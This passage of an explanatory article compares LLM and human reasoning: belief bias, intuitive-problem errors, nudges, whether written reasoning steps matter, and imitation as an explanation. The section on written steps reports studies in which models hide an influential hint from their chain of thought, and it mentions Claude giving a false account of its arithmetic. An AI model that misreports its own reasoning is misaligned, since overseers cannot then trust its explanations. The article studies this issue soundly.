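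When Loo and colleagues instead trained Gemma on the correct answers, it became more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation. Much of the close match therefore came from training on human behaviour. What Gemma learned from that behaviour was fairly general, because it carried over to 20 rules the researchers had left out. But it barely carried over to a rule about majorities, a concept missing from the other rules.

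David Badre, a Brown neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the study, told The Brown Daily Herald that the networks seemed to rely on "similar underlying computations" (*LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*). The match in learning curves makes this plausible, but nobody examined Gemma's internal computations. Loo and colleagues leave open whether the match comes from Gemma's concepts or from how it revises its guesses. They also left newer models to future work.

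### Believable conclusions

"All birds have lungs. Eagles have lungs. Therefore, eagles are birds." Many people accept this argument, although the conclusion doesn't follow. Replacing eagles with horses makes the mistake obvious. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, and people show more of it when they have to answer quickly.

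*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites several studies that found the same tendency in LLMs. How strong it is depends on the model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms where logic and belief agree and on others where they conflict. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy when they agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
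|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than the two most biased models in the table. Training a model to reason doesn't always remove the bias either, as the Qwen model shows. The strongest models of late 2026 probably rarely make this mistake, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped making it in 2025. Losing the bias doesn't make a model less like a person, because people can also learn to check an argument's form.

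Psychologists disagree about whether people have a sense of logic that their beliefs interfere with, or whether they never fully separate an argument's form from its content. A finding about LLMs looks more like interference. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 study that traced a three-stage circuit for syllogisms and found that other attention heads contaminate it with beliefs. This could explain how a model can process the right form of inference and still accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

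### Different biases and small changes

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* tested LLMs on new versions of this problem and of the one about Linda the bank teller. The oldest versions of GPT-3 gave no sensible answers. Later ones made the same mistakes as people, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered correctly. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* describes the same rise and fall in humanlike mistakes.

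The researchers concluded that people and LLMs have different biases and respond differently to strategic cues, such as an instruction to think step by step. The questions that were hardest for people weren't always the hardest for the models. Few models gave correct and intuitive answers at rates close to those of people, and most did much better or much worse. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

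Newer open models can also be accurate overall without making most of their errors on the same problems as people. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people and eight LLMs to complete sequences with patterns such as ABBACDDC. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the three most accurate models, but its accuracy across the eight patterns correlated only 0.42 with people's. Phi-4 solved 32% of the problems, yet its correlation was 0.78. These correlations are rough because they are based on only eight patterns.

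Small changes to a problem have sometimes disrupted LLMs more than people. Pinier and colleagues describe a study by Lewis and Mitchell in which GPT models did worse than people when letter-string analogies used an altered alphabet or when the answer options changed order. Webb and colleagues later found that GPT-4 reached about human accuracy with a shuffled alphabet if it could run code. Its earlier failures came partly from trouble counting positions in the alphabet, so they weren't good evidence that it couldn't identify the analogy.

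More recent evidence concerns nudges, which change how a choice looks without changing the options, for instance by preselecting one. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* finds that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still susceptible in 2025. More reasoning made the strongest models about as resistant as people, who are also susceptible. For GPT-5, even low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort. Both models are now more than a generation old, so this sensitivity should be measured again in their successors.

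### Whether the written steps do the work

Using token counts to measure effort assumes that the tokens help the model reach its answer. A longer chain of reasoning always involves more computation, but the model may not need it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that discouraging a small reasoning model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm" shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy.

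Researchers can test whether a written step matters by changing it. If a model tracking the five cups writes ADCBE and someone swaps two of the letters, its final answer should change accordingly. If the answer stays the same, the model was tracking the cups in some other way. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which corrupting a step stopped having an effect about 70–85% of the way through the chain, presumably because the answer was already determined by then.

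A chain of thought can also leave out what determined the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would say so. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1–20% of cases in one 2025 study. A 2026 study of 12 open models found much higher faithfulness, from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it depended more on how a model had been trained than on its size. In another study, training that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy, which makes sense because such training does not reward honest explanations.

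The words a model writes while reasoning sometimes hardly matter to its answer. Arthur cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as a chain of thought on some tasks, and others in which models reasoned by passing vectors forward without writing anything. De Varda told MIT News that models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. He suspects that the real computation doesn't happen in language. People with severe damage to their language areas can also still reason.

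Written steps may serve as working memory, as an inaccurate report, or as extra time. In the cup problem with a long enough list, the steps have to serve as memory, because a single pass doesn't have enough layers. On a short question that the model could answer at once, they may contribute little. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 is an example of an inaccurate report.

More deliberation can also hurt performance. People who describe a face in words can become worse at recognizing it. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* examined six tasks on which thinking makes people worse and found that a chain of thought made leading models worse on three of them. Since the other three didn't show the effect, human experience is only a partial guide to when a model should use a chain of thought.

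### Imitation as a rival explanation

LLMs learn to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald that this makes it hard to know whether human-like behaviour comes from "shared fundamental principles" or from imitation. A model might accept the argument about eagles because people tend to endorse arguments whose conclusions they believe, and its training data includes many examples of this.

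Effort should be harder to copy than errors, because people seldom write down how long they spent on a problem. But textbooks give longer solutions to harder problems, and a model could learn from these how much to write. Still, imitating solutions doesn't seem to be enough to match people's effort. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to reason by copying the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The average correlation with people's times was 0.64 for the original models but 0.34 for the smaller ones, although their reasoning looked similar. This counts against the simplest version of the imitation theory, but it doesn't rule out imitation altogether, because the original models had also learned from human text before their reinforcement learning.

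Training networks on data that contain no human behaviour would better test whether they share principles with people. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) explores one possible shared principle. People learn rules better from an orderly sequence of examples, but learn by trial and error better when the examples are mixed. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports that an AI system trained for the study had two ways of learning that interacted much like people's working memory and long-term memory. If networks that have never seen human choices also show such a trade-off, they can't have copied it from people.

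Researchers could test belief bias in the same way. A program would invent a world of imaginary animals and write facts and logic problems about them, with conclusions that are equally often true and false. The correct answers would depend only on logic. They would train one network on this material and an identical network on the same material plus made-up judgements that favour believable conclusions. If both networks accepted invalid arguments with true conclusions, the bias would probably come from learning facts and logic together, which people also have to do. If only the second network did, imitation would be the better explanation.

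To compare effort, researchers could train a network from random weights to solve puzzles by trial and error, with the time spent on each puzzle left for the network to learn. The Sokoban network that walked in circles while its plan improved already does something like this. Researchers could compare its pauses with people's times on the same levels, and check whether it abandons the same attempts that people do. A match on hard levels alone would prove little, since any planner needs longer when the route is longer. Stronger evidence would be that both the network and people paused on one level but not on another with an equally long route.
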